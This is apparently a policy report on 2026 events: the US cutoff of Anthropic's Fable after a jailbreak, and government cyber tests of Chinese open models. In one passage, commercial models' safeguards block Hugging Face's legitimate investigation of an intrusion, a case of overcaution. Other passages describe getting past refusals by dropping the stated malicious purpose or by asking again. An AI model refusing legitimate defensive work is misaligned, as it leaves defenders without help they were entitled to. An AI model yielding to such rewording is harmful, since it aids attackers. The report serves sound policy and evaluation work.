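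Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China or Russia would get the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. This could reflect a real case, but the regulation he used requires such a risk, so he would have had to cite it either way.

The way the dispute ended also suggests that the jailbreak was the reason for the cutoff. Fable stayed off until Anthropic had trained a better classifier for it, which would not stop a Chinese group from using Mythos through stolen or borrowed accounts. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department had shut Fable down, but according to Anthropic, researchers from the department's own testing body, CAISI, tested both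 the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

### Was the order worth it?

Officials had to decide before anyone knew the extent of the jailbreak. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, and Anthropic had said at release that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Officials could lift a ban within weeks but couldn't undo a successful attack on a hospital. Anthropic fixed the reported problem in under three weeks and agreed to closer testing of its future models. Amodei himself had argued that month that the government should be able to block a model with unacceptable risks, though on the basis of outside assessment and with protection against political favoritism.

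The order had little of either. Kessler told the House committee that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said such assessments were CAISI's job.

The administration's other disputes with Anthropic made the order look worse. The Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to allow every lawful military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection. An official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level and so did not pose the same risk, which would explain why only Anthropic received a letter. But the jailbreak had not demonstrated anything at Mythos's level.

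Within two days, security experts objected in an open letter organized by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. They called models like Mythos "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. They said the jailbreak had only let Fable review code for security problems, which they did not regard as an offensive ability. They also complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders," Cybersecurity Dive reported.

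These claims are in tension. If other models are nearly as good as Fable, defenders lost little because they could switch. But if Fable was so much better that losing it hurt defenders, it would have helped attackers too. The experts' stronger argument is that defenders obey such an order at once, while attackers use whatever models they can get.

In *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, reposted by the University of Georgia, the security researcher Bruce Schneier argued that no restriction of this kind could last. He said small open models could already match Fable with more careful prompting, and he expected other models to match its creativity and persistence "within months—slightly longer for open-source models." Later events partly support his argument. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which could apparently also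 build exploits on its own. Mythos 5 was newer, so this does not show that an open model had caught up with it.

Schneier's argument is stronger against a lasting ban than against a short one, because eighteen days can be enough to close a gap in a product's safeguards, even if rivals catch up six months later. In a separate essay on Schneier on Security, *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026), he called for public money for open models whose origins and biases people can inspect, so that society does not have to take the companies' word about the risks. He did not claim that the technology was safe.

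The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) also criticizes the administration's priorities. It argues that models can now find flaws faster than people can repair them, so the time before others catch up is best spent on repairs. Instead, the administration restricted access to the models while proposing to cut $700 million from CISA, the agency that helps American organizations defend themselves against cyberattacks. A government could, however, restrict a model for a few weeks and also pay for repairs.

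Another critic, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the episode might make AI developers less open with the government about their models. That would be serious, because officials rely on companies to report problems that nobody else can see. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributed the problem to a lack of intermediate steps. The government has no standard way to evaluate a model's risks and no proportionate remedy when it finds one, so it falls back on emergency export controls and private pressure.

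### Did it help China?

The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research institute, argued in July that ad hoc controls on American models could help China because foreign companies that have built their work around an American model now know they may lose it overnight. They can avoid this risk by downloading a Chinese open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expected much of the world to prefer such models "at least on the margin," according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

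Khan also thought the policy contradicted itself. In Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, he said that banning Fable while selling China the chips it needs to develop its own version was a gift to China. The same article reports that Microsoft and other companies were considering how to offer Chinese models on their platforms.

The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* judges that Chinese models are unlikely to equal Mythos soon, but cites reports that they could do most of what Fable does. The comparison with Fable is the relevant one for most customers, who want a model for programming or office work.

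Still, most of this was a forecast. Chinese open models had passed American ones in downloads a year earlier, and customers already had good reasons to choose them, especially price. CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between the United States and Europe, says customers in Europe and Asia were looking for less erratic suppliers after the ban. That is plausible, but the effect of 18 days in June would be hard to separate from a trend that was already under way. The Peterson Institute also pointed out that relying on Chinese models has its own risk, because Beijing might stop its companies from publishing their best ones, for example if someone used one to attack Chinese targets.

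### What the allies lost

Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took it away within days. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but the order barred its staff because they were foreigners. Chatham House objected that shutting out allied testers leaves everyone, including the United States, with less evidence about the risks.

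Other French politicians shared President Macron's worry that models could disappear overnight. Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure if they control it. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) names Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among politicians who agree on little else but called for "sovereign AI", AI that a country controls itself. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable when they lost access. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed Britain for putting AI safety rules ahead of building competitive AI.

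The order was probably not aimed at Europe. Americans lost the models too, and IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that it covered foreigners mainly because export law was the only tool immediately available. But an accidental cutoff does as much damage to a ministry that depends on the models as a deliberate one, and is harder to prevent through good relations with Washington.

Allied governments have since tried both to secure access and to depend on it less. At the G7 there were attempts to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give chosen countries access to the most advanced models. Chatham House expected the scheme to deepen other countries' fear of a gap between those with access and those without.

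Foreign users got Fable back on July 1. Anthropic and Washington still decide who can use Mythos. The broader program Anthropic set up in October helps security professionals who qualify, but it does not give their governments a right to the model, and Lutnick's warning that he could reimpose the controls applies to all of them.

Plans to build European capability are larger and slower. The European Union's InvestAI program aims to raise €200 billion, partly for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, a single American data center with some 550,000 chips. The gigafactories would use imported chips, and European industry pays about twice as much as American industry for electricity. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published Cyber Shield, a blueprint for AI agents that look for weaknesses and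 defend systems in real time. In December 2026 the leading models still came from American and Chinese companies.

### The independence a smaller state can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski think most states should not try to build a frontier model. They cite estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Meanwhile, better methods halve the computing needed to reach a fixed level about every eight months. If both trends hold for three years, the changes are:

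cost of a leading training run: 3.5<sup>3</sup> ≈ 43 times higher

computing needed for today's level: 2<sup>36/8</sup> ≈ 23 times lower

A country could soon train a model as good as today's best for a small fraction of today's cost, but the leaders would have moved far ahead by then. Growth in spending may slow as companies run short of electricity and money. Even then, a state would need experienced researchers, and very few are available to hire.

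Spending alone has not made countries independent either. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and publishes its own open-weight models, but it uses American chips, and to get them it accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. About 70 percent of the national AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have a foreign partner, usually an American one. A country that builds its own data center to avoid American cloud companies still needs American chips, and in January 2025 the US government was ready to limit the number that most of its European allies could buy.

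Woodward and Rogoyski recommend more modest kinds of independence, with rough costs. They would have been of different use on June 12:

| What the state would have | Approximate cost | Use in a sudden cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Its own computers to run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Essential work continues, on a weaker model |
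| Open-weight models adapted to its language and needs | Less than $10 million per model | Some, if they run on domestic computers |
| People who can test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | They know which substitute is good enough |
| Control over its data, and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly for legal and administrative work | Little, since this guards against foreign access to its data |

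The first of these comes closest to protecting against another cutoff like the one in June. It works best with open weights, because an American company would need permission to export the weights of a closed model if Washington revived controls on them. The domestic model would be weaker than the best American one, but much defensive work doesn't need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski give the examples of sorting through security logs, deciding which updates to install first and reviewing code. In Anthropic's tests after the jailbreak, Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable, which supports their point about code review.

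Woodward and Rogoyski warn that this gives a country a minimum level of defense, not equality with its attackers. Criminals and spies can use open models too, and can sometimes misuse closed ones through ordinary accounts. A country that loses access to frontier models could therefore face attackers with better tools than its defenders have, so Woodward and Rogoyski also want allies to negotiate guarantees of access, even if those allies build a reserve of their own.

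The history of satellite navigation suggests that allies will put only limited trust in such guarantees. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and the risk that it might cut off access entirely was enough to persuade Europe to pay for Galileo. Russia and China also wanted their own systems, GLONASS and BeiDou, and the three together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI are even harder to believe, because the models belong to private companies with duties to their shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

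But sovereign AI is harder than the comparison with Galileo suggests. Europe could pay for Galileo once and then maintain it, because a navigation system does the same job for decades. A frontier model falls behind within months, so Europe would have to build a new and more expensive one every year to keep up.

The encryption controls of the 1990s are a more hopeful precedent for countries without frontier developers. Those controls failed because the methods spread anyway, and Woodward and Rogoyski add that experts can take such knowledge with them when they move. The June order could have encouraged such moves by barring Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models they worked on. Rozenshtein warned that a lasting rule of this kind would make it very difficult for American companies to attract the foreign talent they depend on. Some of those researchers would presumably have joined developers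 elsewhere.

American companies fought the encryption controls for years because they were losing foreign sales. AI developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have the same reason to fight cutoffs, which makes long ones less likely. In June, though, the Commerce Department acted in a single evening despite Anthropic's foreign revenue.

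## June to August 2026: government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

On June 16, 2026, four days after the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. A month later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. Foreign customers had regained access to Fable 5 by then, but they had learned that they could lose it.

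Within three days, Moonshot stopped taking new K3 subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights allowed other companies to run K3 on their own chips. Moonshot published them as promised, but under a restrictive license, according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

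Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* that most ideas about AI safety assume that a few companies run the powerful models and can check who uses them. Nobody can check who uses K3. Moonshot did not submit the model for the White House's new 30-day review. Dean Ball, a former White House official who now works for OpenAI, remarked that the program "really is voluntary."

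The security implications depended on how well the two models could hack. The spring estimates had mostly measured general ability, so government testers examined hacking separately.

### AISI measures the lag in hacking

In its July study, AISI gave each model 70 separate hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks included finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit a person with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten.

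GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

AISI also ran each model ten times on the 32-step network attack that it had used to test Mythos Preview. The simulated network has about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to take it over. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and got about as far as Opus 4.5.

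| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match on the 70 tasks | Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Closest match on the simulated network | Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a 100-million-token run on the network | $46 (Opus 4.5 and 4.6: about $85) | $1.19 |
| Average cost of a task that both compared models always solved | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |

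AISI summarized these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months. That fits GLM-5.2 but understates the lag for V4 Pro, which did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that had been out for seven months and was not at the frontier when it was released. On this test, V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the best closed models.

AISI gives the network results less weight than the 70 tasks because it has only a few such ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill that the next step requires or because it loses track of a long operation.

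One run with Opus cost as much as about 70 runs with V4 Pro. The extra runs only help an attacker if the model sometimes succeeds, but on tasks that V4 Pro could reliably do, it was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5. These figures are based on advertised prices, though AISI ran the open models through other providers.

AISI estimated the lag from the point when closed models were as good as GLM-5.2. After that point, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would make the same jumps.

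### GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests

The American testers reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2 using different tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's hacking ability is similar to that of Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. Its overall ability is similar to that of GPT-5.2, from six months earlier. These are some of the scores, as percentages:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
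|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 75 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking-contest problems) | 39 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |

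GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 in mathematics and science but scored little more than half as high on ExploitBench. Z.ai had claimed that the model's programming ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose questions are secret.

In CAISI's tests, whether GLM-5.2 refused a hacking request depended heavily on the wording. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to write exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks that stated no malicious purpose, so a criminal can get around the safeguards by leaving the purpose out. AISI got past V4 Pro's occasional refusals even more easily, by asking again.

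GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. It did better at resisting hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document for the model to obey. None of the public attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. It also resisted attacks that an automated system kept improving for longer than other open models did, but not for as long as the American models. Resistance to hijacking protects honest users of GLM-5.2, while refusals mainly protect people whom others might use the model to harm.

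### Kimi K3 and the hardest exploits

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of K3 on July 23, a week after Moonshot announced the model and before it released the weights. Because of how K3 was hosted, they could not run some of their usual tests and relied mainly on ExploitBench and the 32-step network.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then has to write the most powerful exploit it can. Real attackers face a similar task when a software maker has published an update that many people haven't installed.

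A model earns credit for up to 16 capabilities per flaw. The easiest are reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. Harder ones include reading and writing the program's memory at will and controlling which instruction it runs next. The final capability is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. A score of 32 percent corresponds to about five capabilities per flaw, and 76 percent to about twelve.

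| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws for which the model achieved arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network takeovers, out of 10 attempts | no figure | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test. But it never produced a complete exploit, while the strongest American models did so for about half the flaws.

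Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the testers did not name those models. The models were probably newer than Mythos Preview, which had scored 57 percent in CAISI's tests for the GLM-5.2 report. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had scored about 40 percent in the same tests. The two sets of tests are not exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in one and 24 percent in the other. Still, K3 seems to have been within about ten points of models that American companies were already selling to the public, and much further from the best models.

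The network results give a rough estimate of how far K3 lagged behind the leading models. K3 averaged 17 steps, just above the average of about 16 for Opus 4.6, which had been released a little over five months earlier, in February. Mythos Preview, announced in April, had averaged 22. Judged by the first complete takeover, K3 was only three months behind, because Mythos Preview had first managed one in April. However, K3 was not yet as reliable as the leading models.

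A single success in ten attempts is hard to interpret. It would not be surprising if K3's true success rate were 2 percent, or 40 percent. The magazine TechInformed observed that the completed run showed K3 could finish the attack under test conditions, not how reliably it could attack real companies. An unreliable model can still be dangerous to organizations in general, because a criminal can try many of them. If K3 really succeeds one time in ten, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

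1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.65

An attacker who wants to break into one particular company has a harder time, since a failed attempt may alert its security staff.

### Why a strong general model can be weak at exploits

When Moonshot announced K3, voters on Arena preferred its web page designs to those of any American model. A week later, K3 did not complete any exploits in the government tests. These results are compatible for several reasons.

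Many general tests have become too easy to separate good models from excellent ones. In CAISI's table, all four models scored at least 97 percent in contest mathematics. Some hacking tests are too easy as well. One early user found that K3 solved nearly everything in Cybench, a set of hacking-contest problems, but Opus 4.7 had already done so.

Long tasks also magnify small differences. Suppose that an attack has 32 steps, that a model has the same chance p of getting through each one, and that a failure ends the attempt. Its chance of finishing is then

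p<sup>32</sup>

A model that finishes one time in ten has a probability p ≈ 0.93 of completing each step, and one that finishes seven times in ten has p ≈ 0.99, so the two would look about equally good on single steps. In real attacks, some steps are much harder than others and a model can often try again, but the same thing happens with exploits. A model that can crash V8 but can't control V8's memory gets no further, however good it is at everything else.

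Frontier models' hacking ability had also improved very quickly. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in hacking, a shorter lag than in general ability, yet Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench.

Uneven gaps like these also appear between American models. Opus 4.8 was within three points of Mythos Preview in contest mathematics and on GPQA, but 19 points behind on ExploitBench.

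The way Moonshot trained K3 may be another cause. Clark suspected that the company had tuned it to well-known benchmarks at the expense of other abilities, though he gave little evidence. The Decoder suggested in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that K3 may have learned from the answers of Anthropic's models, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests.

Early users disagreed about how weak K3 was at hacking. A security researcher who posts as s1r1us found it worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his tests. This puzzled him because he thought hacking was largely a matter of understanding code, which K3 did well. Malte Ubl ran it on a private hacking test and placed it close to GPT-5.5. The two sets of tests may have required different skills, since s1r1us's included exploits for V8.

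### What the tests left out

The tests probably made the open models look weaker than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, and says it therefore slightly underestimated what they can do. A determined attacker could make that effort and also train a downloaded model further. The token limits may also have lowered K3's scores, because it tends to use a lot of tokens. On ExploitBench, CAISI's setup allowed 300 messages per flaw.

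CAISI also published a chart of combined hacking scores over time. K3's score comes from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores include more kinds of hacking. If K3 is unusually bad at writing exploits, the chart understates its overall hacking ability. The testers called the assessment preliminary and gave K3 a wider margin of error for this reason.

The simulated network flattered every model, since it had no defenders and its builders had deliberately left a path open.

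The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison exaggerates what a criminal can get from those models. A criminal with an ordinary account has to get past their classifiers, whereas the released version of K3 did what the testers asked. K3 might therefore be more useful to him for some tasks than a much stronger American model, but the joint assessment did not measure this.

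### Had the American lead gone?

The joint assessment appeared during an argument about whether China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* began, "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone," and relied on Arena's rankings. K3 had ranked first there in front-end coding, which is programming the parts of software that users see, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of OpenAI's new models. In Arena's general text ranking, K3 was ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model until June, and it cost 40 percent less.

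Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI." According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he wrote that China's lag of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks." K3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's index.

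Moonshot itself said that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said the Axios headline was wrong and compared the excitement to the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. He put the lag at four months or more, with six as his best guess. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, found K3 very good but roughly where he would have expected a Chinese model to be by then.

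| Estimate | Basis | K3's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk | General performance | "A matter of weeks" |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Preliminary score on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Mowshowitz | Many tests and users' reports | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Dean Ball, OpenAI | His own programming work with K3 | Level with the best public models of January to March |
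| Ryan Greenblatt, AI safety researcher | Estimated quality of K3's initial training only | About 8 months |
| Joint assessment | Average steps on the simulated network, compared with AISI's result for Opus 4.6 | A little over 5 months |

Fedasiuk's estimate of "weeks" fits the Artificial Analysis index, which emphasizes programming and tools. Most of the broader estimates, and the network test, point to four to six months. Ball works for a competitor of Moonshot, but his estimate was hardly hostile, since he said that K3's performance could not be dismissed as a product of distillation.

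K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index is perhaps the best evidence against a sudden leap. It put K3 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. K3 was also larger than any earlier open model, and larger models tend to be better. Mowshowitz thought that the benchmark results overstated K3's ability and that, after correcting for this, it might be no better than one should expect from a Moonshot model of that size.

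Axios was more convincing about customers. A company that wants a model for web pages or office work may not care that it can't break into Chrome, and may prefer a model close to the frontier that it can run on its own machines to a slightly stronger one that it can't. But K3's price advantage was smaller than it first appeared. Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost $0.95 per task on average, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5 but only $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

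For officials worried about hacking, the government tests were better evidence than Arena. They showed that the American lead in the most dangerous abilities was still large in July. They also showed an open model taking over a whole simulated network, which no model had done before April.

### AISI's follow-up

AISI had promised to test K3 in the same way as GLM-5.2 once Moonshot published the weights. AISI and CAISI updated their joint assessment on August 12. AISI's next public comparison in the series came only on December 8, after Moonshot had released a stronger model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held." Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out, and published the weights in November.

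*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes AISI's tests on three new ranges, which have stronger security than the old network. On the first, a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, the models started outside the network without login details. K3.1 Pro finished once in ten attempts, and Mythos 5 never got past step 21. A successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

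Neither model could complete the third range, which has no known weakness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models completed it in every run they finished, so the best closed models had advanced again.

AISI made too few attempts to rule out modest differences between K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5. It had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards, while K3.1 Pro ran as released and refused nothing. In July, K3 had taken over a network once, with no antivirus software or other active defenses in place. Less than five months later, AISI reported that K3.1 Pro could work around antivirus software. AISI did not test exploit development, K3's greatest weakness, this time, so it is unclear whether Moonshot has fixed it.

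## July and August 2026: does withholding a model help when others release theirs?

Kimi K3 revived an idea that the Trump administration had dropped a year earlier: keeping Chinese open-weight models out of American companies. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes what officials had considered in 2025:

- The Commerce Department thought about adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that Americans need a license to supply. It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains.
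- The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber director considered a public warning about Chinese developers.
- The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all of these, but some of those officials had left by July 2026. The week after Moonshot announced K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" (Uren 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

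An Entity List designation alone would probably not have stopped Americans from using the models. Z.ai was already on the list, and American companies could still download GLM-5.2. But the government could also discourage companies from using the models through its purchasing rules and public pressure, and one of Axios's sources said it was already doing so.

### The companies take sides

OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers about powerful open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that developers lose control over weights once they publish them. OpenAI complained about distillation and asked for a national framework for evaluating new models, but said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness." One of its executives, however, warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated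 by Chinese open models, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026).

Both companies sell closed models and would gain if their cheaper competitors disappeared. David Sacks accused them of wanting the government to eliminate open-source competition. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies had proposed a ban on open models. Start-ups feared higher prices. In a letter quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026), 179 of them said that losing foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence."

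On July 24, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other companies and organizations published a joint statement defending open weights. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, and by August 3 more than 270 had signed, including Amazon. In the statement, which appears in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities." They also say that many independent users will find and repair more flaws than a few closed developers can.

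The signatories also had commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Microsoft rents out the computers. OpenAI had published open weights itself and objected mainly to Chinese developers, so the statement's omission of China probably made it easier for OpenAI to sign.

Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied in a company post that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." He wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to cover Chinese models too to be effective, so Beijing would have to agree.

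Neither Anthropic nor the signatories publicly supported a ban, but they disagreed about who benefits from wider access. Amodei thought attackers were at least as likely as defenders to gain more, and he wanted to use tests to settle the question.

The government has not restricted Chinese models since. In August the White House completed its framework for voluntary reviews of new models. It did not plan to publish the text, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework does not restrict open models after release. The same week, five Democratic senators complained in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026) that sudden limits on American models were giving customers a reason to choose Chinese ones.

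By November, officials were discussing a milder measure, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Companies that use Chinese models would have to disclose this on their websites. This would include Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The requirement might also have applied to the government, since one of its websites had used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

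On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers had bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace it. The comparison is about dependence on a Chinese supplier, so it does not help decide whether keeping a dangerous model from the public protects anyone.

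### Whom does a restriction delay?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a developer deciding whether to withhold an AI model that is useful for both attack and defense. Commey distinguishes three groups that the choice affects. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and well-funded criminals, can steal weights, distill a closed model or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organizations, often with little money.

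If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each have to wait until they find an adequate substitute. Commey describes the waits by two rates per year, λ<sub>S</sub> for the adversaries and λ<sub>D</sub> for the defenders. A higher rate means a shorter wait. Someone with a rate of λ has to wait 1/λ years on average, and the chance of having a substitute by time t is

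1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>

Commey's baseline uses rates of 0.95 and 0.70, which he chose only as an illustration:

| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per year | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance of having a substitute within one year | 61% | 50% |

If the developer had released the model immediately, both groups would have had it from the first day. If it withholds the model, adversaries are 11 percentage points more likely than defenders to have an equivalent after a year. The group with the higher rate is more likely to have an equivalent at every date, so a restriction gives adversaries a relative advantage exactly when their rate, λ<sub>S</sub>, is greater than the defenders' rate, λ<sub>D</sub>. This advantage holds only on average. With the baseline rates, defenders still find a substitute first 42 percent of the time, or 0.70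 / (0.70 + 0.95).

The restriction delays adversaries too, so their advantage is only relative. A hospital might prefer that nobody has the model for a year, even if criminals then get it a few months before the hospital does.

When a group has several independent ways to get a substitute, the rates for each way add up. Suppose Chinese open releases add 2 per year to each group's baseline rate. The average wait falls to about 4.1 months for adversaries and 4.4 months for defenders, so free downloads nearly remove the adversaries' advantage. If the US government then forbids American companies to use Chinese models, and only the defenders obey, their average wait returns to 17 months while the adversaries' stays at about four.

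American defenders could still use American models, unless the models were withheld or their safeguards blocked the work. In July Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had broken into, tried to investigate the intrusion with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, running on its own machines, to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Uren, the company said this took hours instead of days.

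Commey cautions that Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, and that nobody compared them with GLM-5.2 on the same evidence. Hugging Face is also in the business of hosting open models. Still, an American company under attack used a Chinese model for defense, and some proposals in Washington would have made that harder. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready on one's own machines for work that the hosted models reject.

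### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and release it to everyone later. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI program, Daybreak, provide such early access, though neither company has promised to publish the weights afterward. Once a software maker repairs a flaw and its customers install the update, attackers can no longer exploit it, whatever model they have. A few months of early access could therefore permanently protect people from the flaws repaired in that time.

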